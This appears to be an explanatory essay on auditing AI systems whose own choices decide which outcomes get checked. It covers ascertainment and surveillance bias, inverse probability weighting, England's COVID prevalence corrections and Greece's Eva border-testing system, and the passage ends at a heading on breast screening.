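# Auditing AI systems whose own actions decide which outcomes get observed

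## When a system decides which of its errors can be seen

Many AI systems pick out cases for people to look at. A tax authority uses a model to score returns, and its inspectors open the ones with the highest scores. A company with a chat assistant uses a classifier to send some conversations to reviewers. People then learn the truth about the cases the system picked, but usually about very few of the others. Such a system is hard to audit because most of the evidence about its mistakes comes from the cases it picked. Statisticians call this problem ascertainment bias, which means that the known cases differ systematically from the full set of cases. Epidemiologists have long faced it, since diseases are found where doctors look for them, and they have methods for correcting the resulting figures. Whether those methods work on an AI system depends on a few assumptions, some of which the system's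 design can break.

In a hypothetical example, a system scores 10,000 cases and flags 1,000 of them. Reviewers check every flagged case and confirm 300, so the system's precision, the share of flagged cases that are true cases, is 30%. An auditor will also want its sensitivity (called recall in machine learning), the share of all true cases that the system flags, but nobody has checked the other 9,000 cases. If the auditor counts them as negative, the only true cases on record are the 300 that the system flagged, and the calculated sensitivity is 100%. A system that flagged cases at random would also score 100%, because only flagged cases are checked.

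Now suppose the reviewers also check a random sample of 450 of the 9,000 unflagged cases, regardless of score, and find 10 true cases. Each unflagged case had a 1 in 20 chance of being sampled, so each one checked represents 20, which gives an estimate of about 200 missed cases.

| | Unflagged cases counted as negative | After the random check |
|---|---|---|
| True cases missed | 0 | about 200 |
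| Prevalence (share of all cases that are true cases) | 3% | about 5% |
| Sensitivity | 100% | about 60% |
| Precision | 30% | 30% |

The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only ten cases, but the auditor still knows much more than before. A 95% confidence interval for the number of missed cases is roughly 95 to 365, which puts sensitivity somewhere between 45% and 76%.

The same gap appears in real data. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a language model labels job postings as remote or not remote. A researcher who read only a sample of the postings labelled "remote" would have found the label nearly always right and looked no further. The errors were among the postings without the label. Which postings were missed mattered as well as how many, so the audit broke the misses down by employer's field, pay and posting length. In the worked example, the 200 missed cases might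 be spread evenly or fall mostly on one group of people, and the 10 that were found are too few to tell.

### Hospitals that look for blood clots

Surveillance bias is a kind of ascertainment bias in which one group or place records more of an outcome because people look harder for it there. Elliott Haut and Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University described it in a 2011 commentary with the phrase "the more you look, the more you find". HealthExec's *JAMA commentary* reports that their example was deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that can travel to the lungs and kill. Some doctors scan badly injured patients for clots before symptoms appear, while others think this is unnecessary and wait. A hospital that scans these patients finds more clots and can treat them early, but its published clot rate goes up, so a patient comparing hospitals by that rate would avoid it.

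*Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) tested this on 954,926 surgical discharges from 2,786 US hospitals. It sorted the hospitals into four groups by how often they ordered scans. The lowest group ordered 32 scans per 1,000 patients and recorded 5.0 clots per 1,000, after adjustment for patients' risk; the highest ordered 167 and recorded 13.5. Hospitals with more accreditations and other signs of quality gave preventive treatment slightly more often (95.5% against 93.3%) but had higher clot rates (6.4 per 1,000 against 4.8). Dividing the scan figures by the clot figures gives roughly one clot for every six scans in the lowest group and one for every twelve in the highest. The additional scans found clots less often, as expected if doctors scan the most worrying patients first, but they still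 found some. Reviewers working down a list of AI scores are in much the same position.

A comparison between hospitals cannot show whether more scanning leads to more recorded clots or the reverse, since a hospital whose patients really do have more clots will also order more scans. Changes within one hospital are harder to explain this way. Kodadek and Haut (2016), in *Screening and Diagnosis of VTE*, describe a trauma centre where scans rose fourfold and recorded clots tenfold after it introduced routine screening. Mohan, Guru and colleagues (2026), in *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, report on patients with severe brain injury who had received clot-preventing drugs. Recorded clot rates were 5.5% where doctors scanned only patients with symptoms and 20.7% where they scanned twice a week. These rates come from a handful of patient groups that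 differed in other ways, so scanning probably does not account for the whole gap, but in every comparison more scanning went with more recorded clots.

Penalizing hospitals for each recorded clot makes the problem worse by discouraging scans. Kodadek and Haut quote a summary of this incentive: "No screening, no DVT, no punishment" (DVT is deep vein thrombosis). They preferred to judge hospitals at least partly on whether patients received preventive treatment, which does not depend on scanning. US policy has since moved in the opposite direction. *Venous thromboembolism performance measurement in the United States* (Braun, Kolbusz and colleagues, 2024) lists a clot rate among the indicators behind Medicare's performance-based payments. In July 2026 CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, adopted a new clot-rate measure and dropped two measures of preventive treatment, according to its fact sheet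 *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026). The definition published by the eCQI Resource Center, a US government site for such measures, excludes minor clots that often clear up by themselves and includes some clots that send patients back to hospital within 30 days. But it still requires a scan to count a clot during the original stay, so a hospital that does not scan will not record any of these clots.

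### Where records and reality part

Scanning habits affect which patients get a check. An AI system's records can also go wrong at three later points, and the remedies differ.

The worked example went wrong in how it selected cases for checking. Machine-learning researchers call the resulting data selective labels because the true outcome is known only for cases that received a certain decision. Medical statisticians use the term verification bias when a test's own result influences who gets the definitive check, which distorts the test's measured accuracy. Checking a random sample of cases fixes only the selection problem.

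Reviewers may miss true cases. If they recognise only 80% of them, flagged and unflagged alike, the real total is 625 instead of 500, but sensitivity is still 60% because they miss the same share of both groups. If reviewers try harder on flagged cases, the sensitivity estimate will be too high. For example, if they catch every true case among the flagged and only half among the unflagged, the system actually missed 400 and its sensitivity is 43%. False confirmations also matter, especially when the harm is rare. A reviewer who wrongly confirms 1% of harmless cases will produce four or five false finds in a sample of 450, nearly half of the ten found.

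Hiding the flag from the reviewers is the obvious precaution. Medical trials have the same problem when doctors know which treatment each patient received and therefore watch some patients more closely. In *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, Núñez and Matthews (2025) distinguish the true outcome from the recorded one and rank outcomes by how easily this uneven attention distorts them. They exempt only death from any cause. Self-reported headaches and anxiety are among the most easily distorted, and many of the harms that people want to audit in AI systems, such as misleading answers, seem closer to these symptoms than to death.

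When somebody then acts on a case, the action can change the outcome. Suppose the 10,000 cases are patients and a flag brings early treatment. Of the 700 flagged patients who stayed well, perhaps 100 would have fallen ill without it, but they are recorded as false alarms. Without treatment, the flagged group would have contained 400 true cases, and precision would have been 40%. More checking cannot recover this number, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment. This effect of a deployed prediction on the outcomes it predicts is called performativity.

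Last, developers retrain the system on some of the results. If they label the 9,000 unflagged cases as negative, they mislabel the 200 of the 500 true cases that the old version missed. If they train only on checked cases, the new version gets no examples from below the old threshold. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) classifies such feedback loops and explains how they can amplify a bias over time.

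### What an auditor may be asking

People often confuse three questions: how common the harm is, how often the system errs, and what deploying the system changes. Evidence that answers one may be useless for answering another.

Prevalence is a property of the population rather than the system, so a random sample of that population would measure it. The flags are useful for this only because they show reviewers where true cases are concentrated. To measure the system's errors, an auditor needs the truth about both flagged and unflagged cases, which the 450 extra checks provided. Neither the prevalence nor the error rates show what deployment changed. The system in the example flagged 300 of about 500 true cases, but staff working without it might have found 350 by their own judgement, or 50. Measuring the effect of deployment requires a comparison with what would have happened without the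 system.

Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that deploying a prediction amounts to changing policy, and that evaluators should treat it that way. Some of their examples show that a system's accuracy can be only loosely related to its effect. An observational study of Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils will drop out of school suggested that it had little or no effect on pupils' outcomes. In a large pilot, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers, but the caseworkers largely ignored it, so even good recommendations could not have changed much.

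### Weighting the checked cases

The step from 10 finds to 200 missed cases is an instance of inverse probability weighting. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if case $i$ is a true case and 0 if not, let $R_i$ be 1 if somebody checked it and 0 if not, and let $X_i$ stand for everything on record about it before the check, including its score. The probability of being checked, which statisticians call the propensity, is

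$$\pi(X_i) = \Pr(R_i = 1 \mid X_i).$$

The method counts each checked case as one divided by this probability. The estimated number of true cases among all $N$ cases is

$$\hat{T} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{R_i Y_i}{\pi(X_i)}.$$

For flagged cases $\pi$ is 1, and for unflagged cases it is 450/9,000, or 0.05. So $\hat{T} = 300/1 + 10/0.05 = 500$. The flagged cases contribute 300 of this total, so the estimated sensitivity is 300/500, or 0.6. Dividing $\hat{T}$ by $N$ gives the estimated prevalence.

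Epidemiologists have used this design for a long time. Mansournia and Altman (2016), in *Inverse probability weighting*, describe a mental health study in which patients filled in a short screening questionnaire and researchers then gave some of them a definitive diagnostic test, oversampling those who had screened positive. Inverse probability weights correct for the oversampling. The worked example has the same design, with an AI system's score in place of the questionnaire.

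The formula requires two assumptions. Missing at random means that, among cases with the same recorded data, whether a case is checked does not depend on its true outcome ($\Pr(R=1 \mid X, Y) = \Pr(R=1 \mid X)$). Positivity means that every kind of case has a nonzero chance of being checked ($\pi(x) > 0$ for every $x$ that occurs in the population). If both hold, the average of $R\,Y/\pi(X)$ over cases with given $X$ and $Y$ is $Y \cdot \pi(X)/\pi(X) = Y$, so the weighted sum is right on average.

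Choosing the extra checks at random guarantees that the missing-at-random assumption holds, but other ways of choosing them do not. Suppose the 450 extra checks came from complaints, and turned up 100 of the 200 missed cases because people complain when something has gone wrong. An auditor who gave each check a weight of 20 would report 2,000 missed cases and a sensitivity of 13%. Recording more about each case can help if the added information explains who complains. But the auditor then has to estimate the probabilities of being checked from a model. Mansournia and Altman call this use of weighting more controversial than weighting with known probabilities, because nobody can be sure that the model includes every variable that matters. The Begg and Greenes correction, a standard remedy for verification bias in medical testing, also relies on the missing-at-random assumption.

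### Why a fixed threshold breaks the method

Unlike complaints, which violate missing at random but largely preserve positivity, a fixed threshold violates positivity. Baumann formalizes the simplest decision rule, in which the system flags a case only if its score exceeds a number $\tau$. If reviewers check all flagged cases and no others, the probability of being checked is 1 for flagged cases and 0 for the rest. Missing at random holds because the recorded score alone determines whether a case is checked, but positivity fails for every unflagged case. The formula would have to give those cases a weight of one divided by zero. In practice they drop out of the sum, which gives $\hat{T} = 300$ and an estimated sensitivity of 100%.

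Human experts can create the same gap in the data without a threshold. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) gives the example of physicians who confidently rule out a test for some patients and never order it, so the data include no outcomes for such patients.

More data will not fix this. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, distinguish two ways a group can end up with no observations. Sometimes its members could have been in the data but by chance were not, which becomes less likely as the sample grows. Sometimes they could not have been in the data at all, and then no sample size is large enough to determine the quantity without further assumptions. If the worked example, without the random check, were ten times larger (100,000 cases, 10,000 flagged, 3,000 confirmed), the margin of error on precision would shrink from about three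 percentage points to about one. But the number of missed cases could be anything from 0 to 90,000, so sensitivity would still lie between 3% and 100%, the same range as in the smaller dataset.

Zivich and colleagues list the options for causal studies, and these carry over fairly directly to an audit of such records. The auditor can narrow the population, which here means reporting precision for flagged cases and making no claim about the rest. The auditor can also report bounds, the lowest and highest values that the data allow, like the 3% and 100% above. Or the auditor can fit a model to the flagged cases and extrapolate below the threshold, assuming that the pattern continues.

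It is hard to check from the observed data whether a model can be trusted for cases that are never observed. *Data integration of non-probability and probability samples with deterministic predictive mean matching* (2024) includes a simulation in which some people could never enter the sample, as when a survey reaches only those with an internet connection, although selection was still independent of the outcome given the recorded data. With a regression model, the confidence interval contained the true value in 97% of runs for one simulated outcome and in 30% for another, non-linear one. In a real audit, nobody would know which kind of outcome they had. More flexible machine learning does not solve the problem. Zivich and colleagues point to a small dataset in which a random forest, a common prediction method, gave usable probabilities at one setting and a division by zero at another.

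An auditor with access to the deployed system can have reviewers check a random sample of unflagged cases, which gives every such case a chance of being observed. Epidemiologists often lack this option. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) analyzes this approach for systems that shortlist items from a large collection. A uniform random sample of the excluded items gives a guaranteed upper limit on how many relevant ones the system missed, and adding a second sample gives a lower limit on recall. The proofs assume that the reviewers' labels are correct and that the system was fixed before anyone saw them. If a developer looks at the 10 missed cases and lowers the threshold until the system catches most of them, the guarantee no longer holds for the same 450 checks, and the new version needs a fresh random sample.

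## COVID-19 testing in England and at the Greek border

In 2020, England and Greece both collected large numbers of COVID-19 test results from people who were not a random sample of any population. In England, many people took a test because they had symptoms or some other reason to suspect infection, and statisticians later used a random survey to correct the counts. In Greece, an AI system called Eva chose which arriving travellers to test, and its designers used their knowledge of how it chose them to estimate what other policies would have found. No AI system chose whom to test in England, but the English correction can account for a person's chance of being tested depending on whether they are infected, which ordinary weighting cannot do.

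### Two misleading figures from the same tests

England's main testing programme served hospital patients, health and care workers, contacts of known cases and people with symptoms such as a lost sense of smell. Nicholson, Lehmann and colleagues (2021), in *Improving local prevalence estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infections using a causal debiasing framework*, point out that this distorts the two obvious estimates of prevalence in opposite directions. The share of tests with a positive result is too high, because infected people were more likely to take a test. The number of positive tests per head of population is too low, because many infected people never took one. (Epidemiologists call the first figure "test positivity", which has nothing to do with the positivity condition for weighting.)

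Inverse probability weighting would not help here because the data are not missing at random. Symptoms made infected people more likely to take a test, and the test counts do not record symptoms.

England also had a random survey, REACT. Its researchers invited people drawn from the health service's list of registered patients, according to *SARS-CoV-2 infection and vaccine effectiveness in England (REACT-1)*. The survey ran for 19 rounds between May 2020 and March 2022 and processed 2.5 million swabs, according to *A Bayesian model for repeated cross-sectional epidemic prevalence survey data*. That was enough for a national estimate but too few for a precise estimate in a single town. In the three winter rounds that Nicholson and colleagues compared most closely, each local authority had between 248 and 2,387 survey tests, while the main programme had between 1,117 and 42,458 tests per authority.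 If 5 of 500 survey swabs are positive, the estimated prevalence is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 2.3%.

Nicholson and colleagues therefore used the survey to measure how biased the ordinary tests were across a whole region, where the survey was precise. They then used that measurement to correct the much larger local counts from those tests.

### Delta, and a worked example

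They expressed the bias as a single number,

$$\delta = \log\left(\frac{\text{odds}(\text{tested} \mid \text{infected})}{\text{odds}(\text{tested} \mid \text{not infected})}\right),$$

where the odds are a probability divided by one minus that probability. If infection makes no difference to who takes a test, $\delta$ is 0. If $\delta$ is 3, the odds of taking a test are $e^3$, or about 20, times higher for infected people.

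Suppose that in a region of 5 million people, 65,500 take a test in one week and 4,000 of them are positive. The survey estimate of prevalence in the region is 0.4%, or 20,000 infected people. So 20% of infected people took a test (odds of 0.25), compared with about 1.2% of uninfected people, or 61,500 of nearly 5 million (odds of about 0.0125). The odds ratio is 20, and $\delta$ is 3.

One town in this region has $M = 200{,}000$ people. That week it records $N = 4{,}000$ tests, of which $n = 400$ are positive. The positive share is 10%, and there are 0.2 positives per 100 inhabitants. Since nearly everyone is uninfected, the chance that an uninfected person took a test is roughly $(N-n)/M$, or 1.8%, which corresponds to odds of 0.0183. Multiplying these odds by 20 gives odds of about 0.37 for an infected person, or a probability of about 27%. If the 400 positives are 27% of all infected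 people in the town, about 1,480 people are infected and prevalence is 0.74%.

In symbols, where $\operatorname{logit}$ turns a probability into the logarithm of its odds and $\operatorname{logit}^{-1}$ reverses this, the estimated number of infected people is

$$\hat{I} = \frac{n}{\operatorname{logit}^{-1}(\delta + \hat{\nu})}, \qquad \hat{\nu} = \operatorname{logit}\left(\frac{N-n}{M}\right).$$

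This is still a form of inverse probability weighting, as each positive test counts for 1/0.27, or 3.7, infected people. But the probability in the denominator is specific to infected people, and nobody could work it out from the test counts alone. The same town's counts fit very different levels of infection:

| Assumed delta | Infected people who took a test | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
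| 0 | 2% | 10% |
| 2 | 12% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 50% | 0.40% |
| No upper limit | 100% | 0.2% |

The two raw figures are the extremes. The positive share is correct if infection has no influence on testing, and positives per head is correct if every infected person takes a test. In between, changing $\delta$ by one roughly halves or doubles the estimated prevalence, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the town's $\delta$ matches the region's. In a town where a large employer tests all its staff every week, $\delta$ would probably be lower than elsewhere in the region, and using the regional value would underestimate prevalence.

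The actual method carries the uncertainty in $\delta$ through each step instead of using a single value. It estimates a range for $\delta$ in each of nine regions for each week with survey data, smooths these estimates over time, and averages over the plausible values when it corrects each local authority's data. It can also allow for false test results and for people who still test positive after they stop being infectious.

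### Checking the correction, and keeping it current

Nicholson and colleagues tested their estimates against local survey figures that they had kept out of the calculation. They estimated $\delta$ from REACT's regional totals, used it to correct the local test counts, and compared the results with REACT's figures for each local authority. The average error was −0.08 percentage points in the November 2020 round, −0.07 in January 2021, 0.01 in February, and no larger than 0.03 in the next two rounds.

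This test is easier to pass than it may seem, because the regional totals and the local figures come partly from the same swabs. Errors should therefore roughly cancel across a region even if the correction gets individual towns wrong. For single towns, the corrected estimates were consistent with the survey's, but the survey's local estimates are imprecise, so a moderate error in one town could easily go unnoticed. In a harder test, the researchers left out the January round and inferred $\delta$ from the other rounds, which gave an average error of 0.05 points, with wider margins. The estimates also held up when the researchers calculated a single $\delta$ for the whole country.

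They also used the corrected figures to estimate whether infections were growing in each area, and compared this with the change in case numbers a week later. The rank correlation was 0.73 where cases were common and 0.29 where they were rare. This is some evidence that the estimates follow the epidemic's direction, but it cannot show that their level is right, since case numbers come from the same selective tests.

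A value of $\delta$ soon goes out of date because it depends on the testing programme as well as the disease. Suppose that next week the town offers 4,000 more tests to randomly chosen people who have not yet been tested, while prevalence stays at 0.74%. These tests would find about 22 more infections. The true $\delta$ would fall from 3 to about 2.3, because many more uninfected people would be tested. An analyst who kept using 3 would estimate prevalence at 0.48% and report that infections had fallen by a third.

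This is why Nicholson and colleagues estimated $\delta$ again with each round of the survey. Its value may have differed more between regions before September 2020 and after March 2021 than in the months between, although the margins of error were wide and often overlapped. Leaving out the January round shows that the method can bridge a gap between surveys, but it gives less evidence of how well the method works after the last survey, when nobody can tell how far $\delta$ has moved.

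Some of the people REACT invited did not take part, so its sample was not perfectly random. Its researchers weighted the responses to make them representative of England. But if infected people were less willing to respond than others of the same age and area, some error would remain, and the estimate of $\delta$ would include it.

Later work has mostly reused the corrected figures. *Interoperability of statistical models in pandemic preparedness* (2021) used them in several epidemic models, and *Integrating wastewater and randomised prevalence survey data for national COVID surveillance* took its local prevalence estimates from the same method. This reuse makes the corrections more valuable, but it also spreads any error in $\delta$ to models whose users may never have heard of $\delta$.

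### How Eva chose travellers

Greece reopened its borders for the 2020 tourist season without enough tests for everyone. Laboratories relied on specialised PCR machines, and new ones took three to six months to arrive. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, describes Eva, the system that they and the Greek government used to ration the tests. Eva ran at all 40 points of entry from 6 August to 1 November 2020. In August and September it processed forms from about 41,830 households a day, and Greece tested about 17% of the households that arrived.

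Each household filled in a form at least 24 hours before arrival, giving its country and region of origin and the age group and gender of the person who completed it. Eva sorted travellers into types, starting with one type per country. Once a week it ran a LASSO regression (a method that keeps only the most useful predictors) on the past two weeks of test results. If travellers from one region had tested positive noticeably more often than others from the same country, Eva made that region a separate type. Age and gender never proved useful, probably because the form described only one member of the household.

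The next step was to estimate prevalence for each type, which was difficult because only about 2 in 1,000 travellers were infected. In a companion paper, *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, the same team calculated that the raw share of positive tests was typically wrong by 1.8 percentage points, about nine times the typical prevalence. Simply guessing zero for every country would have been more accurate. Eva therefore used a method called empirical Bayes, which pulls each type's estimate towards an average:

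$$\hat{r}_k = \frac{S_0}{S_0 + n_k}\, r_0 + \frac{n_k}{S_0 + n_k} \cdot \frac{x_k}{n_k}.$$

Here $x_k$ is the number of positives in the last $n_k$ tests of type $k$, $r_0$ is the average prevalence across similar types, and $S_0$ determines how strongly the estimate is pulled toward $r_0$. Eva calculated $r_0$ and $S_0$ from recent results. Suppose $r_0$ is 0.2% and $S_0$ is 300. A type with 1 positive in 100 tests has a raw share of 1%, but its estimate is 0.4%, since one positive could easily be chance. A type with 50 positives in 5,000 tests has the same raw share, and its estimate is 0.95%.

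Eva then scored each type by adding an allowance for uncertainty to its estimated prevalence, a method adapted from the optimistic Gittins index. If two types both have an estimated prevalence of 0.2%, but one estimate comes from 5,000 tests and the other from 50, the type with 50 tests gets the higher score because its true prevalence could be much higher.

Eva allocated each day's tests one at a time to the type with the highest score, within each port's capacity. Results took up to two days, so this rule alone would have kept choosing the same type while results were pending. To prevent this, Eva added the expected result to its records after each allocation. For a type with an estimated prevalence of 0.2%, that meant adding 0.002 of a positive and 0.998 of a negative. This left the estimate unchanged but made it more certain, which lowered the type's score and allowed other types to be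 chosen.

### Why Eva also tested low-risk travellers

This is a multi-armed bandit problem, in which each choice brings an immediate gain and also determines what data will be available for the next one. A greedy system would give every test to the types with the highest estimated prevalence. This would find more infections at first but create what Bastani and colleagues call a blind spot. Eva ignored results more than 16 days old because prevalence changed so quickly. A type that went untested for that long would have no data of its own, and its estimate would drift back to the average. Unless that average was high enough for the type to be tested again, an outbreak among those travellers would not show up in the estimates. Unlike a fixed threshold, which breaks the positivity condition from the first day, a greedy system can start with data on everyone and lose it through its own choices.

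The addition for uncertainty was meant to prevent this. Bastani and colleagues also made Eva treat all its estimates as less certain than they appeared, and adjusted by how much until every type with enough arrivals received at least 500 tests every two weeks. They describe 500 as roughly the number that would distinguish a prevalence of 0.5% from one of 0.1% "with high probability". This seems optimistic, because 500 tests would still find no infections about 8% of the time at 0.5%, and would find at least one about 39% of the time at 0.1%. Still, the minimum was enough to reveal a large outbreak, and it kept some data coming in from most types.

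After an initial surge, about 40% of Eva's tests went to travellers a greedy rule would not have chosen. Estimated prevalence among the people tested was only about 20% lower than under the greedy rule, because most of that 40% went to medium-risk types of traveller. Some Greek officials initially thought such tests wasteful, so the designers showed them charts of the uncertainty around each estimate to explain why the tests were needed.

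The surge came in mid-August, when Greece began requiring travellers from several more countries to test negative before departure. Eva's estimates had helped officials make these decisions. A week after such a decision, prevalence among arrivals was on average 44% lower, and the number of arrivals 39% lower, than the team's models predicted without it. Because the requirement changed who travelled, the old test results were a poor guide to prevalence among new arrivals, and Eva's estimates for these countries had to be redone with new tests.

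Simple averages of adaptively collected test results tend to be too low, even if every type is tested occasionally. If a type's first few tests happen to be negative, the system tests it less, and the low estimate persists. If they happen to be positive, the system tests it more and soon corrects the high estimate. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) cites a series of studies on the bias that adaptive sampling causes in averages.

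Exploration also doesn't help if the people at a chosen place select themselves for testing. Rayo, Faulkner and colleagues (2023), in *Using Bandit Algorithms to Maximize SARS-CoV-2 Case-Finding*, used a bandit algorithm to pick pop-up testing sites in Columbus, Ohio. The algorithm picked sites by random draws, so every site on the list always had some chance of selection. But people decided for themselves whether to walk up and take a test, with small gifts as encouragement. The researchers say they were not trying to estimate prevalence, since a site may produce many positives just because people nearby have nowhere else to get tested. In Greece, by contrast, Eva selected the travellers who had to take a test.

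### What random testing would have found

Greece knew how many infected travellers Eva had caught, but not how many it would have caught with a simpler policy. The government's original plan was to test arrivals at random, with every traveller at a given port equally likely to be picked. Bastani and colleagues estimated the result of that plan by inverse probability weighting. They multiplied the infections found in each group by the chance of a test under random testing, divided by the chance under Eva. In this invented example, both policies use 400 tests on 2,000 arrivals:

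| | Arrivals | Tested by Eva | Infections found | Weight | Estimate for random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 400 | 320 (80%) | 8 | 20/80 = 0.25 | 2 |
| Country B | 1,600 | 80 (5%) | 1 | 20/5 = 4 | 4 |
| Total | 2,000 | 400 (20%) | 9 | | 6 |

Random testing would have found about two-thirds as many infections as Eva. But most of that estimate comes from a single infected traveller from country B. If that person had not been among the 80 tested, the estimate would have been 2 infections, compared with Eva's 8.

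With the real data, Bastani and colleagues estimated that random testing would have caught 54.1% (±8.7) of the infections that Eva caught in the peak season of August and September, and 73.4% (±11.0) in October. By that estimate, Eva caught 1.85 times as many infections as random testing would have in the peak season and 1.36 times as many in October. The gap narrowed because fewer people travelled in October, so Greece could test a larger share of them and the choice of whom to test mattered less.

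These figures also allow a rough estimate of Eva's sensitivity. If testing is random, the share of infected travellers it finds is about the same as the share of all travellers tested, which was about 18% in the peak season and 31% in October. If random testing would have found 54.1% as many infected travellers as Eva did in the peak season, then Eva caught about 34% of all infected travellers in that period. The same calculation gives about 42% for October. This ignores differences between ports and tests that missed an infection, but it suggests that most infected travellers went undetected, even though Eva clearly did better than random testing.

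#### Where the probabilities came from

Weighting requires a known chance of selection, which Eva provided within each traveller type and port. Its score was deterministic, so the same data always produced the same number of tests for each type at each port, but it picked the travellers to be tested at random. If Eva allocated 20 tests to 100 travellers of some type at Athens airport, for example, each had a 20% chance of being tested. Within a type and port, test results are therefore missing at random by design. Border agents tested another 0.6% of arrivals on their own initiative, and the researchers excluded these tests because an agent may have picked someone who looked ill.

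The designers could have used a method that also randomized the choice of types, like the one in Columbus. They preferred a fixed score because officials could see why each type received its tests. As a result, some types could have no chance of a test on a given day, which violates positivity. If a small country sent a few travellers and Eva tested none, the estimate for random testing would leave out any infections among them. The minimum number of tests limited this problem for types with enough arrivals, but not for the rarest.

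For groups that Eva hardly tested, the weights become very large, and one positive result can dominate the total, as in country B. Bastani and colleagues followed a common practice and dropped the combinations of day, port and type with the top 2.5% of weights, both from Eva's total and from the estimate for random testing. This makes the result more stable, but it can also make Eva look better. The largest weights belong to groups that random testing would have tested much more than Eva did, so removing any infections found there lowers random testing's share.

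Another simplification works in the opposite direction. For the evaluation, the researchers defined types by country alone, although Eva had sometimes tested travellers from a risky region more heavily than others from the same country. Suppose 100 of a country's 1,000 travellers come from a city where 10% are infected, and no other travellers are infected. If Eva tests exactly those 100, it finds 10 infections. Because Eva tested 10% of the country's travellers, the estimate for randomly testing 10% is also 10 infections, when random testing would really have found about one. Bastani and colleagues write that their estimates remain unbiased despite this simplification, but that holds only if Eva's choice of regions was unrelated to risk, and the regional types were meant to single out risky regions. As Eva identified only a handful of such regions, the effect was probably small.

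None of these problems seems large enough to overturn the peak-season result, and the researchers calculated their margins of error cautiously. But the comparison does not show how much Eva reduced the spread of the virus within Greece. *Molecular Epidemiology of SARS-CoV-2 in Greece* used viral genomes to trace where infections came from and found that imported infections stayed low after the borders reopened that summer. This is encouraging, but it does not isolate Eva's effect, because entry rules and testing changed at the same time and there was no comparable case without Eva.

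### How much public data could predict

In *Reinforcement Learning for Public Health*, a later chapter on the project, the same team called random testing "a weak benchmark". Greece could also have targeted its tests using other countries' published figures. Bastani and colleagues estimated that in the peak season, testing travellers in proportion to their home country's reported cases would have caught 69.0% as many infections per test as Eva. The estimate was 72.7% using reported deaths and 79.7% using the share of positive tests. In October the three figures were between 87% and 92%, with margins of error of 10 to 12 points, so Eva's advantage by then could have been due to chance.

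They went further and argued that public data contained almost no information about travellers. They trained models on each country's reported cases, deaths and tests over the previous 14 days to predict whether prevalence among its travellers was above 0.5%. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random high-risk country above a random lower-risk one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Four models scored between 0.504 and 0.523. A fifth, which also included an indicator for each country, reached 0.622.

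But the "truth" in this test was Eva's own estimate, which was often based on few infections. With the same invented settings as before (an average of 0.2% and a strength of 300), Eva's estimate for a country with a true prevalence of 0.8% and 500 recent tests would exceed 0.5% only if at least four tests were positive. That would happen 57% of the time. In the other 43%, a model that correctly called the country high-risk would be marked wrong. If a fifth of countries had a prevalence of 0.8% and the rest 0.3%, this noise would limit even a model that separated them perfectly to a score of about 0.79. Noise can therefore explain part of the poor result, but probably not a score as low as 0.52.

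The comparison of testing policies gives a reason to doubt the stronger claim, because it counts actual positive tests and does not treat Eva's estimates as the truth. If public data had been worthless, targeting by them should have done about as well as random testing, which caught 54.1% of Eva's total. Targeting by public data caught 69% to 80%. The AUROC and the policy comparison may differ because the AUROC weights every country equally on each day, including small ones with very noisy estimates, while the policy comparison gives more weight to countries that many infected travellers came from.

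Public data were weak partly because they were late. Bastani and colleagues found that reported cases lagged behind Eva's estimates, most commonly by nine days. They chose the best-fitting of 20 possible delays for each country, so the exact number is somewhat uncertain. In the later chapter, they suggest that the data were also weak because travellers to Greece were probably younger, wealthier and more willing to take risks than the people tested in their home countries.

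Outside the project, Japan tested every arriving passenger, so no algorithm influenced which infections were found. In *Evaluating the Ascertainment Bias of SARS-CoV-2 Using Spatial Backcalculation*, Liu, Anzai and Nishiura (2026) compared these results with reported cases in 25 home countries from October 2020 to July 2021. The share of travellers who tested positive was 1.76 times the prevalence implied by case reports for high-income countries, 25.71 times for upper-middle-income countries and 24.38 times for lower-middle-income countries. Individual countries varied even more, with a factor of about 26 for Nepal and 177 for Pakistan. A model that assumes a given case rate implies the same prevalence in every country will do badly with such data, which fits the improvement Bastani and colleagues saw when they added an indicator for each country.

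The multiples are approximate, because people who feel ill may cancel their trip and Japan required a negative test before departure for most of the period. Kucharski, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *Real-time surveillance of international SARS-CoV-2 prevalence using systematic traveller arrival screening*, warn that such requirements make arriving travellers unrepresentative. Both effects would lower the number of infections found on arrival, so case reports may have understated infections by even more than these multiples.

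Still, before Japan restricted entry in late December 2020, the share of travellers from high-income and upper-middle-income countries who tested positive rose along with reported cases in those countries. Public data thus contained information about changes within a country, even though the same reported case rate could correspond to very different infection rates in different countries. To use these data, Greece would first have had to test enough travellers from each country to estimate how much that country's reports undercounted infections, much as English statisticians needed REACT to estimate $\delta$.

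## Breast screening with AI: cancers confirmed only after recall

Border staff in Greece could test low-risk travellers because a swab is quick and harmless. Doctors confirm breast cancer by examining tissue, though, and they cannot take tissue from a random sample of apparently healthy women just to audit an AI system. To learn how many cancers the system missed, auditors can instead adjust the figures statistically, or wait for missed cancers to cause symptoms and then look for them in a cancer registry.

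### From mammogram to biopsy

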